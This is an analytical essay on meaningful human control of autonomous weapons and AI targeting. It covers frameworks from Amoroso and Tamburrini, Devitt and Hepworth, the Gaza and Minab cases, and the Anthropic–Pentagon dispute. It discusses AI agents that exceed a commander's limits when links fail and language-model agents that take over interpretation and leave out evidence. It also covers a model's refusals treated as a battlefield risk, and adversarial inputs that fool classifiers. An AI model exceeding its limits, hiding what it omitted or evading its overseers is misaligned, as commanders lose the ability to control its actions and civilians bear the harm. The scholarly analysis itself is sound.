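The case for a fail-safe actor depends on machines making different mistakes from soldiers, not necessarily more of them. Researchers have altered a picture of a school bus so slightly that people saw no change, but a classifier labelled it an ostrich. A person might catch such an error even if the machine did better overall, but only if the person didn't habitually accept whatever it proposed.

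Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want states to train operators to resist automation bias. They also want designers to make weapons that give operators information they can understand and access to an explanation of why a target was chosen. They consider weapons that fail this test incompatible with meaningful human control. They conceded that most deep neural networks failed it at the time, so the test would probably rule out the munition before launch. They suggest a looser rule for defences against sudden attack, since operators have no time to read an explanation as a missile approaches. A display could instead use colours to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile.

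They then set out five levels of human involvement, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By international agreement, for example against targets that people have already planned to hit |
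| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can veto | By international agreement, for purely defensive weapons |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone after activation | Never, unless the area and time are so limited that people have in effect chosen the targets |

States would write each exception as an "if-then" rule about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For instance, if a weapon only shoots down incoming rockets in a simple setting, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer this to a single standard for all weapons. A standard that planning alone could satisfy would let a weapon move freely among civilians. Making it strict enough to prevent that might outlaw Phalanx, the ship-defence gun.

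The munition is offensive, and it loiters, which they count as a reason for more human control because the situation on the ground can change while it circles. An operator would have to choose each target, so the 15-second veto in the strike on the farmer would not be enough.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's hardest case is the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for a target inside a box its operator has drawn on the map. It can't loiter, so the operator needs good reason to think there is a target in the box, or the missile will be wasted. They call this case borderline but reject it because no person has chosen the target. They would accept a salvo of missiles that divide among themselves the tanks in a particular line that somebody had already identified.

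They add that an early Brimstone, which worked only autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that a person could guide with a laser. They take this as evidence that even the armed forces that own such weapons have doubts about them. The example is better evidence of doubts about using them in Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were often close together, than in a tank battle in open country.

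Because exceptions need international agreement, no government could exempt its own weapons. Parties might also have to keep records of each engagement and show them to a treaty body that suspected a violation. But governments that want level 5 weapons can refuse to agree to these rules. The text that states adopted in September 2026 sets no default level of control.

### Command instead of control

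Devitt proposes thinking about command instead, since commanders have always been responsible for forces they can't direct from moment to moment. She is mainly concerned with time. A missile defence acts too fast for a person to follow, and an underwater vehicle may go so long without incident that nobody monitoring it can stay attentive. She asks whether people could make the necessary decisions beforehand, while they still have time to think.

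Her model is the advance care directive. Patients began writing these in the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later became unable to decide. An *advance control directive* would similarly authorise what a machine may do while it is out of contact. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would also record the commander's goals and accepted risks, divide responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer, and specify what the machine must log.

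The preparation matters more than the document. The commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. Doctors and courts give less weight to a patient's directive if the patient was poorly informed, and Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. An officer who signed after seeing only part of the evidence would not have decided freely enough to be morally responsible. This resembles tracing, because the signature counts only if the signer understands the weapon.

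Devitt cites extensive evidence that medical directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter, although they have helped in some settings, including with dementia patients. Decisions near the end of life change quickly as the patient's condition changes, and people rarely discuss them in enough depth to anticipate what will happen. She says anyone planning to use autonomous systems in confusing and unpredictable conflicts should take this evidence seriously.

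Her partial answer is that machines are easier to limit than medicine. It may be possible to plan acceptably for a small set of functions, and a machine will keep to what was agreed. But the directives failed in hospitals because circumstances changed in ways that nobody had written down, not because people disobeyed them, and a machine that never departs from its instructions can't correct for that. Nobody can interpret the instructions for a munition whose radio is jammed, whereas a patient usually has a relative or doctor at the bedside to interpret the directive.

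Another difference is that patients consent to risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander signs for risks to other people. Devitt answers a related objection by arguing that commanders also face risks, including moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the farmer still hasn't consented.

#### Mission command for machines

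Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same term differently in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*. They base it on mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Armies call this freedom "disciplined initiative". Hepworth and colleagues want to extend it to machines, partly because an enemy can jam any weapon that depends on constant supervision.

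They illustrate the idea with a story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and requires it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour once the link is restored.

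Most people would want the vehicle to do this, because its cargo might have died if it had waited and the detour endangered almost nobody else. A munition that similarly exceeded its limits might search 40 square kilometres because it had found nothing in 4. The commander would lose a chance to hit a tank if the munition waited, but her approval after the search couldn't undo any deaths it had caused.

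Writing for a US Army association in 2020, Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly meet several principles of mission command, including shared understanding and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these judgements to "yes", with some qualifications, based partly on what the vehicle does in the story. Because they wrote the story themselves, it can illustrate what they mean by shared understanding, but it can't show that any machine has it. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers measure such understanding only in humans and have not defined it for machines.

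Their case against meaningful human control also applies only to some definitions of it. They define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which people can't have over a weapon whose communications are jammed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires neither direct oversight nor the ability to intervene, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

The two versions of command differ most over how much to write down. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with authorised responses to many situations. Hepworth and colleagues would tell the machine what to achieve and let it work out how. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. They recovered because officers on the spot could abandon the plan. A weapon that can abandon its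 plan is harder to predict, so for weapons Devitt's approach seems safer, even though it will sometimes fail to achieve the commander's purpose.

The frameworks also place responsibility differently. Devitt thinks it critical to tie each action in war to specific people. Hepworth and colleagues look for accountability in the unit as a whole, and argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. That chain exists, but everyone in it may have lacked the knowledge or the power that blame requires.

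### When the link goes dead

Suppose the commander sends the munition over all 40 square kilometres for three hours and relies on an operator to catch most of the targets it flags wrongly. Two minutes into the search, before the munition has flagged anything, the enemy jams the operator's link to it. The designers built the munition to carry on without the operator, so its strike is now about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one.

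| Framework | Permits | Forbids | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Carrying on without a link, if the munition is reliable enough and an informed person answers for it | Carrying on here, if the commander wants to spare civilians | How reliable is enough, and whose reasons count |
| Three human jobs | Attacking a particular column that a person has already picked out | Choosing and attacking targets alone in an area this large | How small an area would be acceptable |
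| Advance control directive | Whatever the signed directive authorises when the link fails | Everything else | What a directive may authorise |
| Mission command | Carrying on within the commander's intent | Acting outside that intent or the law | Whether the munition may exceed a limit to achieve the purpose |

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the clearest answer, that the munition must stop. They would probably say the same if the commander had confined it to the small wood where a drone had just filmed five tanks, since the wood would be a search area like the Brimstone's box. That second answer is harder to accept, because if the tanks were still there, the munition would make fewer mistakes alone over the wood than with an operator over the farmland.

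A directive could address this by requiring the munition to continue for ten minutes if the link fails over the wood, and to disarm at once if it fails anywhere else. Devitt doesn't say whether a commander may authorise even that, because she leaves specific prohibitions to each state. But someone would have had to consider the question before the launch.

Under mission command, the munition might find the wood empty, infer that the column had left by the main road, and follow it. An officer might praise a human scout for doing that. But the munition would be leaving the one place where the commander had good reason to expect armour and joining the road that carries much of the district's civilian traffic.

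An army could combine the frameworks. A directive would record what the commander decided the munition should do if it lost its link, and tracing would test whether she understood the weapon well enough for her signature to count. If nobody had made the decision, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would apply and the munition would disarm.

### Australia's attempt at a procedure

In 2019 Australia described its "system of control" to the other parties to the CCW. As Devitt summarises it, control begins with the laws and policies that limit what engineers may design. Testers then look for a weapon's limits, lawyers review it, and its future users train. The government and the military choose which weapons to send and set their operating parameters, and the government must approve the deployment. Finally, commanders receive targeting permissions and rules of engagement for the operation. After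 a use of force, officials can investigate any of these stages, so everyone has to record their decisions.

Devitt wants commanders to take part from the design stage, when they can still influence a weapon's displays and safeguards. This would help because early choices limit later ones. But a long process lets people at each stage assume that someone earlier did the hard part. The reviewer who approved the munition for "rural areas" may have expected commanders to think about traffic, and the commander may have thought the reviewer already had.

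Devitt also led the team that wrote *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a technical report from Australia's defence science agency. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop with more than 100 people from the armed forces, government, industry and universities. It groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and turns each into a plain question, such as who is responsible for the AI or how people can control it.

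The method has three tools. Developers use a checklist to describe the military setting, the decisions that the AI supports and how it will work with its operators. They use a risk matrix to list each ethical risk and what they will do about it. For riskier projects, a contractor also writes a plan for how it will meet legal and ethical requirements throughout development. The report is not official Australian policy, so projects don't have to follow it.

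The tools make developers ask useful questions early, but they don't determine which answers are good enough. A developer could enter "classifier may mistake civilian vehicles for armour" in the matrix, with "operator supervision" as the remedy. That entry would look complete to anyone who didn't know that the operator has 15 seconds to act and that an enemy can jam the operator's link.

### Can anyone fail these tests?

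A common complaint about meaningful human control is that its terms are so vague that no one could fail to meet them. The commander who read only the first page of the manual had the error rates in an annex, and it is unclear whether she was "in a position to understand" the munition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the tracing condition leaves the meaning of "understand" deliberately vague so that designers can adapt it to different systems.

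Kozlovski raises a deeper objection to tracking, which is that reasons often fail to single out one best action. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may have good reasons for each, even though neither career is better and the two aren't equally good. If human reasons don't settle a choice, a machine can't settle it by tracking them.

Suppose the munition finds one tank retreating across an empty field and another advancing past a farmhouse. The law might permit either strike, and experienced commanders could disagree about which to prefer. A designer can write a formula that weighs military value against risk to the family in the farmhouse, but that makes the choice for every commander who uses the munition. Kozlovski doubts that such weights always correspond to anything, because there may be no common unit for comparing the reasons. The paper's example is an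 officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny, where nobody would trust a calculation to find the one correct punishment.

Explanations have the same problem. If the munition's log recorded the tank's advance as the reason for choosing it, investigators would know what counted in favour of that strike but not why this outweighed the farmhouse.

Kozlovski suggests that systems could detect such cases and refer them to a person, among other remedies that still need research. A munition whose communications are jammed can't do this. It could hold its fire instead, but the commander would then miss the chance to strike some lawful targets.

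Defenders can reply that some people fail these tests. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out the lone search over the farmland, and an army that never teaches its commanders what an error rate means fails the tracing test. A vague standard can also be useful for comparing designs. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a classifier that wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in a thousand tracks the commander's reasons better than one that flags twenty. Engineers can work towards better tracking without a pass mark, but a legal reviewer needs one, and the philosophers don't supply it.

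### Paperwork and legitimacy

Elke Schwarz, one of Heller's critics, raises a different worry in her book *Death Machines* (2018). She argues that people have come to treat the ethics of killing as a technical problem that experts can solve with the right rules and equipment. Following the procedure can then seem to prove that a killing was justified, and people stop asking whether it was.

This could happen to the munition. It might have a legal review, a completed checklist, a full risk matrix and a directive signed by a colonel, and still hit civilian vehicles in about half of its strikes. After the farmer's death, the army could present these documents as evidence that everyone had acted responsibly. Devitt worries about ethical decisions becoming a box-ticking ritual. Yet she also expects armed forces to build up and update a library of directives, which would save time but make it tempting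 to copy the last one.

The best reply is that without these files there would often be no record at all. The farmer's family would then have nothing to challenge, and investigators couldn't discover that the reviewer had set no condition about traffic. Devitt argues that when a machine does something unreasonable, people can scrutinise the directive that authorised it. A procedure can also stop an attack. If the form required the commander to write down the share of strikes she expected to hit civilians, she would have to sign beneath "about half", and many officers would refuse.

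That would make the procedure more honest, but it wouldn't fully answer Schwarz. An officer who got the figure down to 6% might sign without further thought, and the people in the 6% would still die. A bad form can make it easier for her not to think about them, but even a good form can't make her do so.

### Whose ideas about control?

The frameworks also draw on a narrow range of thought. Tracking and tracing come from English-language philosophy of free will and knowledge. Devitt bases her account of command on Kant, Mill and Clausewitz. Hepworth and colleagues take their principles from a Prussian tradition as NATO and five English-speaking countries now practise it. They mention a language for directing robot swarms modelled on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia, but its inventors borrowed Jingulu's structure, not any ideas about war or responsibility.

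All these sources start from an individual who has reasons, makes a decision and answers for it. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), an essay about AI in general, Sabelo Mhlambi contrasts this view with ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Someone who holds this ethic might ask which officer was at fault and also what the army now owes the farmer's village.

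One reply is that the underlying law is much less culturally narrow than the theories. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, many cultures have rules about sparing people who don't fight, and Brazil, Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria all helped to shape the 2026 negotiations. Tracking also leaves open whose reasons a system should follow, so a society could build its own values into it.

But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for those reasons among the people who design, regulate and use the system. All of these frameworks treat the people a weapon might hit only as people to avoid hitting. Devitt's outline of a directive has a heading for recovering damaged machines but none for helping the people those machines harm.

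## Targeting software and AI agents that leave humans to approve

These frameworks were designed mostly for weapons that attack without human approval. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which propose targets and wait for a person to approve them. Such systems fall outside both the American definition of an autonomous weapon and the UN characterisation because they require further human input before an attack. A government can therefore follow every rule on autonomous weapons and still rely mostly on software to choose whom to attack.

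Wood and colleagues trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Current systems learn from data. They can recognise a tank in a video feed, search intercepted phone calls, combine the results into one picture of the battlefield and rank the possible responses.

Suppose the commander in the invented case replaces her loitering munition with reconnaissance drones, software that searches their footage, and ordinary guided missiles. The software examines the same 1,000 vehicles with the same error rates, so it shows her about 39, half of them civilian. She must approve each target before a missile is launched, so she is in the loop. But she sees only those vehicles, and only the pictures of them that the software selects. If it leaves out the frames in which a child climbs off a tractor, she can't take the child into account.

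This weakens all three requirements. She doesn't know what the software left out, so she understands less than she appears to. She can refuse any target on the list, but can't ask for a second look at something she has never seen. Her name is on every approval, so she is easy to blame if the software chose badly, which makes her a moral crumple zone. Her review can still catch mistakes that the pictures reveal, if she has time to look at them and automation bias doesn't lead her to accept the label.

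### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel has confirmed that it uses software to find targets in Gaza, but disputes much of what its officers have told journalists about how they use it.

One confirmed system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, told the news site Ynet that the army's AI-supported targeting unit had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. Analysts had previously produced about 50 a year there. In November 2023, a month into the next war, the army said the unit had identified more than 12,000 targets.

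The most serious allegations concern a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in the magazine *+972*. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

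The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and some 3,700 of the people named were not militants. Examining each name for an hour would have taken one analyst more than 18 years, but about 150 analysts could have done it in six weeks. A large army could assign that many, so the size of the list alone doesn't disprove the official account. The time spent on each name would be better evidence, but the public has only conflicting accounts of it from the officers and the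 army.

The two accounts also overlap, because a database that cross-references intelligence becomes a target list if the people using it treat it as one, whatever its designers intended.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images and other intelligence for planners and commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools and said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

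A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one about every 86 seconds. Planners had worked through the target list in the days beforehand, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent approving a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, but he didn't say how much.

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab. This is the strike that Crootof called a tragedy with an AI twist. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 175, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, and most of what is known comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also published Bloomberg's investigation, as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

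According to these officials, the school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade, including separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout.

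Minab had more human approvals than most rules on autonomous weapons would require, but the approvals failed because they weren't independent. If three reviewers each catch 80% of mistakes and work from separate evidence, fewer than one mistake in 100 gets past all of them. If all three rely on the same record, the second and third may catch nothing that the first missed, in which case 20 in 100 get through.

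The software's contribution is disputed. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are true, there was a failure of understanding, in which users relied on a check that Palantir never thought it had promised. The wrong entry was an ordinary human error that could have killed the children without any AI. But planners would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in a few days without such software, and a longer schedule would have given people more chance to look at the playground.

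The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission classed it as an indiscriminate attack. According to Bo and colleagues, that crime has no agreed international definition.

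### Could the same tools protect civilians?

The military case for such software is that commanders already receive more information than their staff can read. Cooper argued that AI lets leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. The Pentagon also expects its newer tools to reduce the risk to civilians.

Conroy has a more detailed version of this hope, in which commanders have a real-time picture of the civilian surroundings. Secure communication with aid organisations and civilians would help keep the picture accurate. Before ordering a strike, commanders could then test its likely effects on the people nearby, including political and economic effects.

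The Minab strike supports her argument in one respect, because satellite images showed the evidence that would have saved the school. Software that compared old database entries with new images might have found it. After the strike, according to Bloomberg's sources, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's later reporting, adds that Central Command now uses more open sources to track where civilians are, and uses AI to check what buildings are for. Some officials and experts still privately think a similar strike is likely.

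Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets on a list have outdated records. A checking program flags 18 of them, and also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 sound targets. If analysts spend an hour on each of the 67 flagged targets and judge them all correctly, only the two outdated records that the program missed remain. The same 67 hours spread over the whole list would allow four minutes per target. Software can therefore improve human judgement by directing it to doubtful cases, if enough people are available to judge them. Ten people could review the 67 targets in a working day, while one would need more than a week. Central Command had reportedly cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site.

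There is little evidence from actual operations about how targeting software affects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines early American use of Maven in Somalia. It reports that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This weakens the claim that better software protects civilians as a matter of course. It doesn't establish that Maven made strikes more dangerous, because harm could have increased for other reasons, such as a change in the rules of engagement or in the fighting itself.

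Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

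Maven brings information together for people to analyse, but a newer kind of software could also do much of the analysis. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) discusses agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In such an agent, the model turns an instruction into a plan, uses tools such as databases or sensors to carry it out, checks the results and tries again until it assesses the goal as met.

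Davidovic focuses on data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources into one account of what is happening. She uses Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril that connects drones, cameras and radar, as a comparison. She finds no public evidence that Lattice has a language-model agent at its centre, but gives reasons to expect armed forces to use such agents for data fusion.

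Her main example is a commander who believes a hostage is in one of several trucks. Programmers of older software had to anticipate each goal, such as raising an alarm when a vehicle crosses a line, and they would probably not have anticipated this one. With an agent, the commander could ask in plain language which truck the hostage may be in. The agent could search all the available sensor data, find that three cameras had recorded a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, identify the most likely truck, and explain why.

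Four features make this possible, and Davidovic argues that each also takes a decision away from people.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What it now decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another drone or switch sensors without asking | When it has enough evidence, and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | Make sense of a video, a patrol report and a radio intercept that disagree | What the evidence and its own instructions mean |
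| Goal-directedness | Turn an order to control the air over a sector into tasks, and reorder them as things change | What the commander's order requires in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush | Which past events should affect a new judgement |

Suppose there are six trucks and the agent reports an 82% chance that the hostage is in the fourth. It ignored one camera because its memory records that shade from trees distorted colours last time, and it stopped searching because it treated 82% as enough. The commander sees the answer and a short explanation, decides that the other five trucks are safe to attack, and approves all five strikes. If the figure is right, there is an 18% chance that she has killed the hostage. The chance may be far higher if the agent was wrong about the shade, but she has no particular reason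 to ask about that.

Programmers can require the agent to consult a person before it relies on weak evidence. But if the language model interprets that rule, the model still decides what counts as weak. An agent's memory also makes its mistakes harder to detect. The agent may treat two situations differently even though they look identical to the operator, who can't easily tell whether it had relevant information in memory or got one of them wrong.

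Davidovic's argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. People want human judgement in the use of force for various reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions.
2. Whichever reason they have, human judgement must at least be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
3. Why one target was hit and another spared depends largely on how someone combined and interpreted the intelligence.
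4. When a language-model agent does that work, it takes over the initiative and the interpretation.
5. So human judgement is no longer a key part of the explanation, and the requirement isn't met even if a person approves the strike.

The second step is the most original. Negotiators in Geneva argued for years about judgement and control, and Davidovic offers a modest minimum that either side could accept. A person who presses a button helps cause the strike, but pressing it doesn't usefully explain why this particular truck was hit.

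The third step of Davidovic's argument may claim too much. She names the data about targets and the intentions behind the mission as the two main causes of a strike. If the commander has ordered attacks on trucks carrying ammunition, that order is a large part of why any truck was hit. Her argument is therefore stronger when the agent also reinterprets the order than when it only sorts pictures.

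#### The objections she considers

One objection is that people already exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. Several policy proposals allow human control to come before deployment. Davidovic agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but thinks judgement made during design and testing can be too remote to serve its purpose. An agent sets its own sub-goals and changes its plan as circumstances change, so the developer's and commander's intentions may not explain the result.

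People could also watch the agent while it works. She takes this option seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who ask for human judgement. But no person could follow so many small decisions at that speed, so another AI system would have to monitor the agent and interpret what it did. The people supervising that second system would be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether a truck was a lawful target.

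The last objection, which governments rely on, is that a human makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a prosecutor who has to decide whether to charge a murder suspect. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the murder weapon, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but she makes this mistake because of what the officer left out.

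Staff have always chosen what a commander sees, so the prosecutor example alone doesn't show that agents are worse than people. But when a human analyst leaves something out, a human judgement still explains the mistake. The Minab inquiry could trace the error to an old classification and to an analyst's notes in the wrong database. If an agent had discounted the playground because of something in its memory, investigators might have found no person whose judgement explained the strike. This matters a great deal to someone who wants humans to be responsible for strikes, but less to someone who only wants fewer civilian deaths, because an agent could in principle leave out less than tired analysts do.

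#### Why she doesn't call for a ban

Davidovic concludes that using such agents for lethal data fusion and battle management is unjustifiable under current and foreseeable conditions. Still, she considers a ban unrealistic because the agents are "here to stay". Companies in many industries use them for similar work, defence firms use them to develop and test other software, and defence ministries are investing in them. She leaves open whether the world ought to ban them if it could.

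Existing use doesn't rule out a ban, since many governments gave up anti-personnel mines that their armies already owned. But a ban on targeting software could be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, whereas an agent that ranks targets may use the same model as one that orders spare parts.

Instead she wants governments to stop treating human approval as their main safeguard where it can't work. She argues that approval then only looks like a safeguard and distracts from measures that might help. She asks for new ways to test agents, including tests with the people who will use them, and for some controls that no language model interprets. One such control might be a fixed list of coordinates that no agent can propose as a target, though it would have saved the school in Minab only if somebody had put the school on it. She also wants limits on how far human judgement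 may be from the outcome, depending on why people wanted that judgement.

### The January 2026 strategy

The American government has chosen to adopt military AI quickly. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, plans to become an "AI-first" force through seven leading projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

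Under the strategy, the armed forces should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must remove "blockers" to rapid use, including obstacles in testing and certification. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to do what people intend.

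This schedule makes it difficult for people to understand the system they are using, because a new language model can interpret the same order differently from the old one. An army that replaces its models every few months would have to repeat its tests each time, including tests with commanders, or rely on results from a model it no longer uses.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises rigorous testing and agents that scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. It also states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. Davidovic could accept all of this as accurate and still object, because she worries about the options the agents present to commanders.

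Other plans remove people from earlier steps. Tom's Hardware quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, as saying that by June 2026 Maven would send commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it. According to the same article, a US defence law for 2026 declares targeting and launch authorisation "inherently governmental" functions. An official who approves a target based on machine-generated intelligence could presumably satisfy that rule.

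### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons for the second. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which lacked the judgement of professional troops and needed safeguards that did not yet exist.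 He said Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon objected to a company deciding how it could use the model. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. According to SecurityWeek, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said on a podcast that he needed a dependable partner who would not "wig out in the middle" as the armed forces gave more autonomy to swarms of drones.

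Both positions have merit. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but they have no such power over a software company. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and refusing to sell it for a task it does badly is one of the few ways designers can still influence its use. Amodei himself wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military, and described his exceptions as limits on broad areas of use.

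On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had received before. But in mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic tools being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). His remark doesn't establish that Claude helped choose targets.

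Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and had wanted to make a public example of the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim".

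On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not think the designation required Anthropic to have hostile motives. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the model's refusals. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court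 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority fears the opposite of what led Arkin to propose weapons that refuse unlawful orders. A model that can decline a task may stop an atrocity or abandon troops under fire, and the people who depend on it can't be sure in advance which it will do.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep the company out of its supply chain.

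The same day, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid using the software for weapons development and for "battlefield management". In his February statement, Amodei listed only the two exceptions and said that the armed forces already used Claude for operational planning, among other things. The difference matters for human control because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not affect any agent that proposes targets for a person to approve, while a ban on battlefield management would cover many of the agents that Davidovic has in mind.
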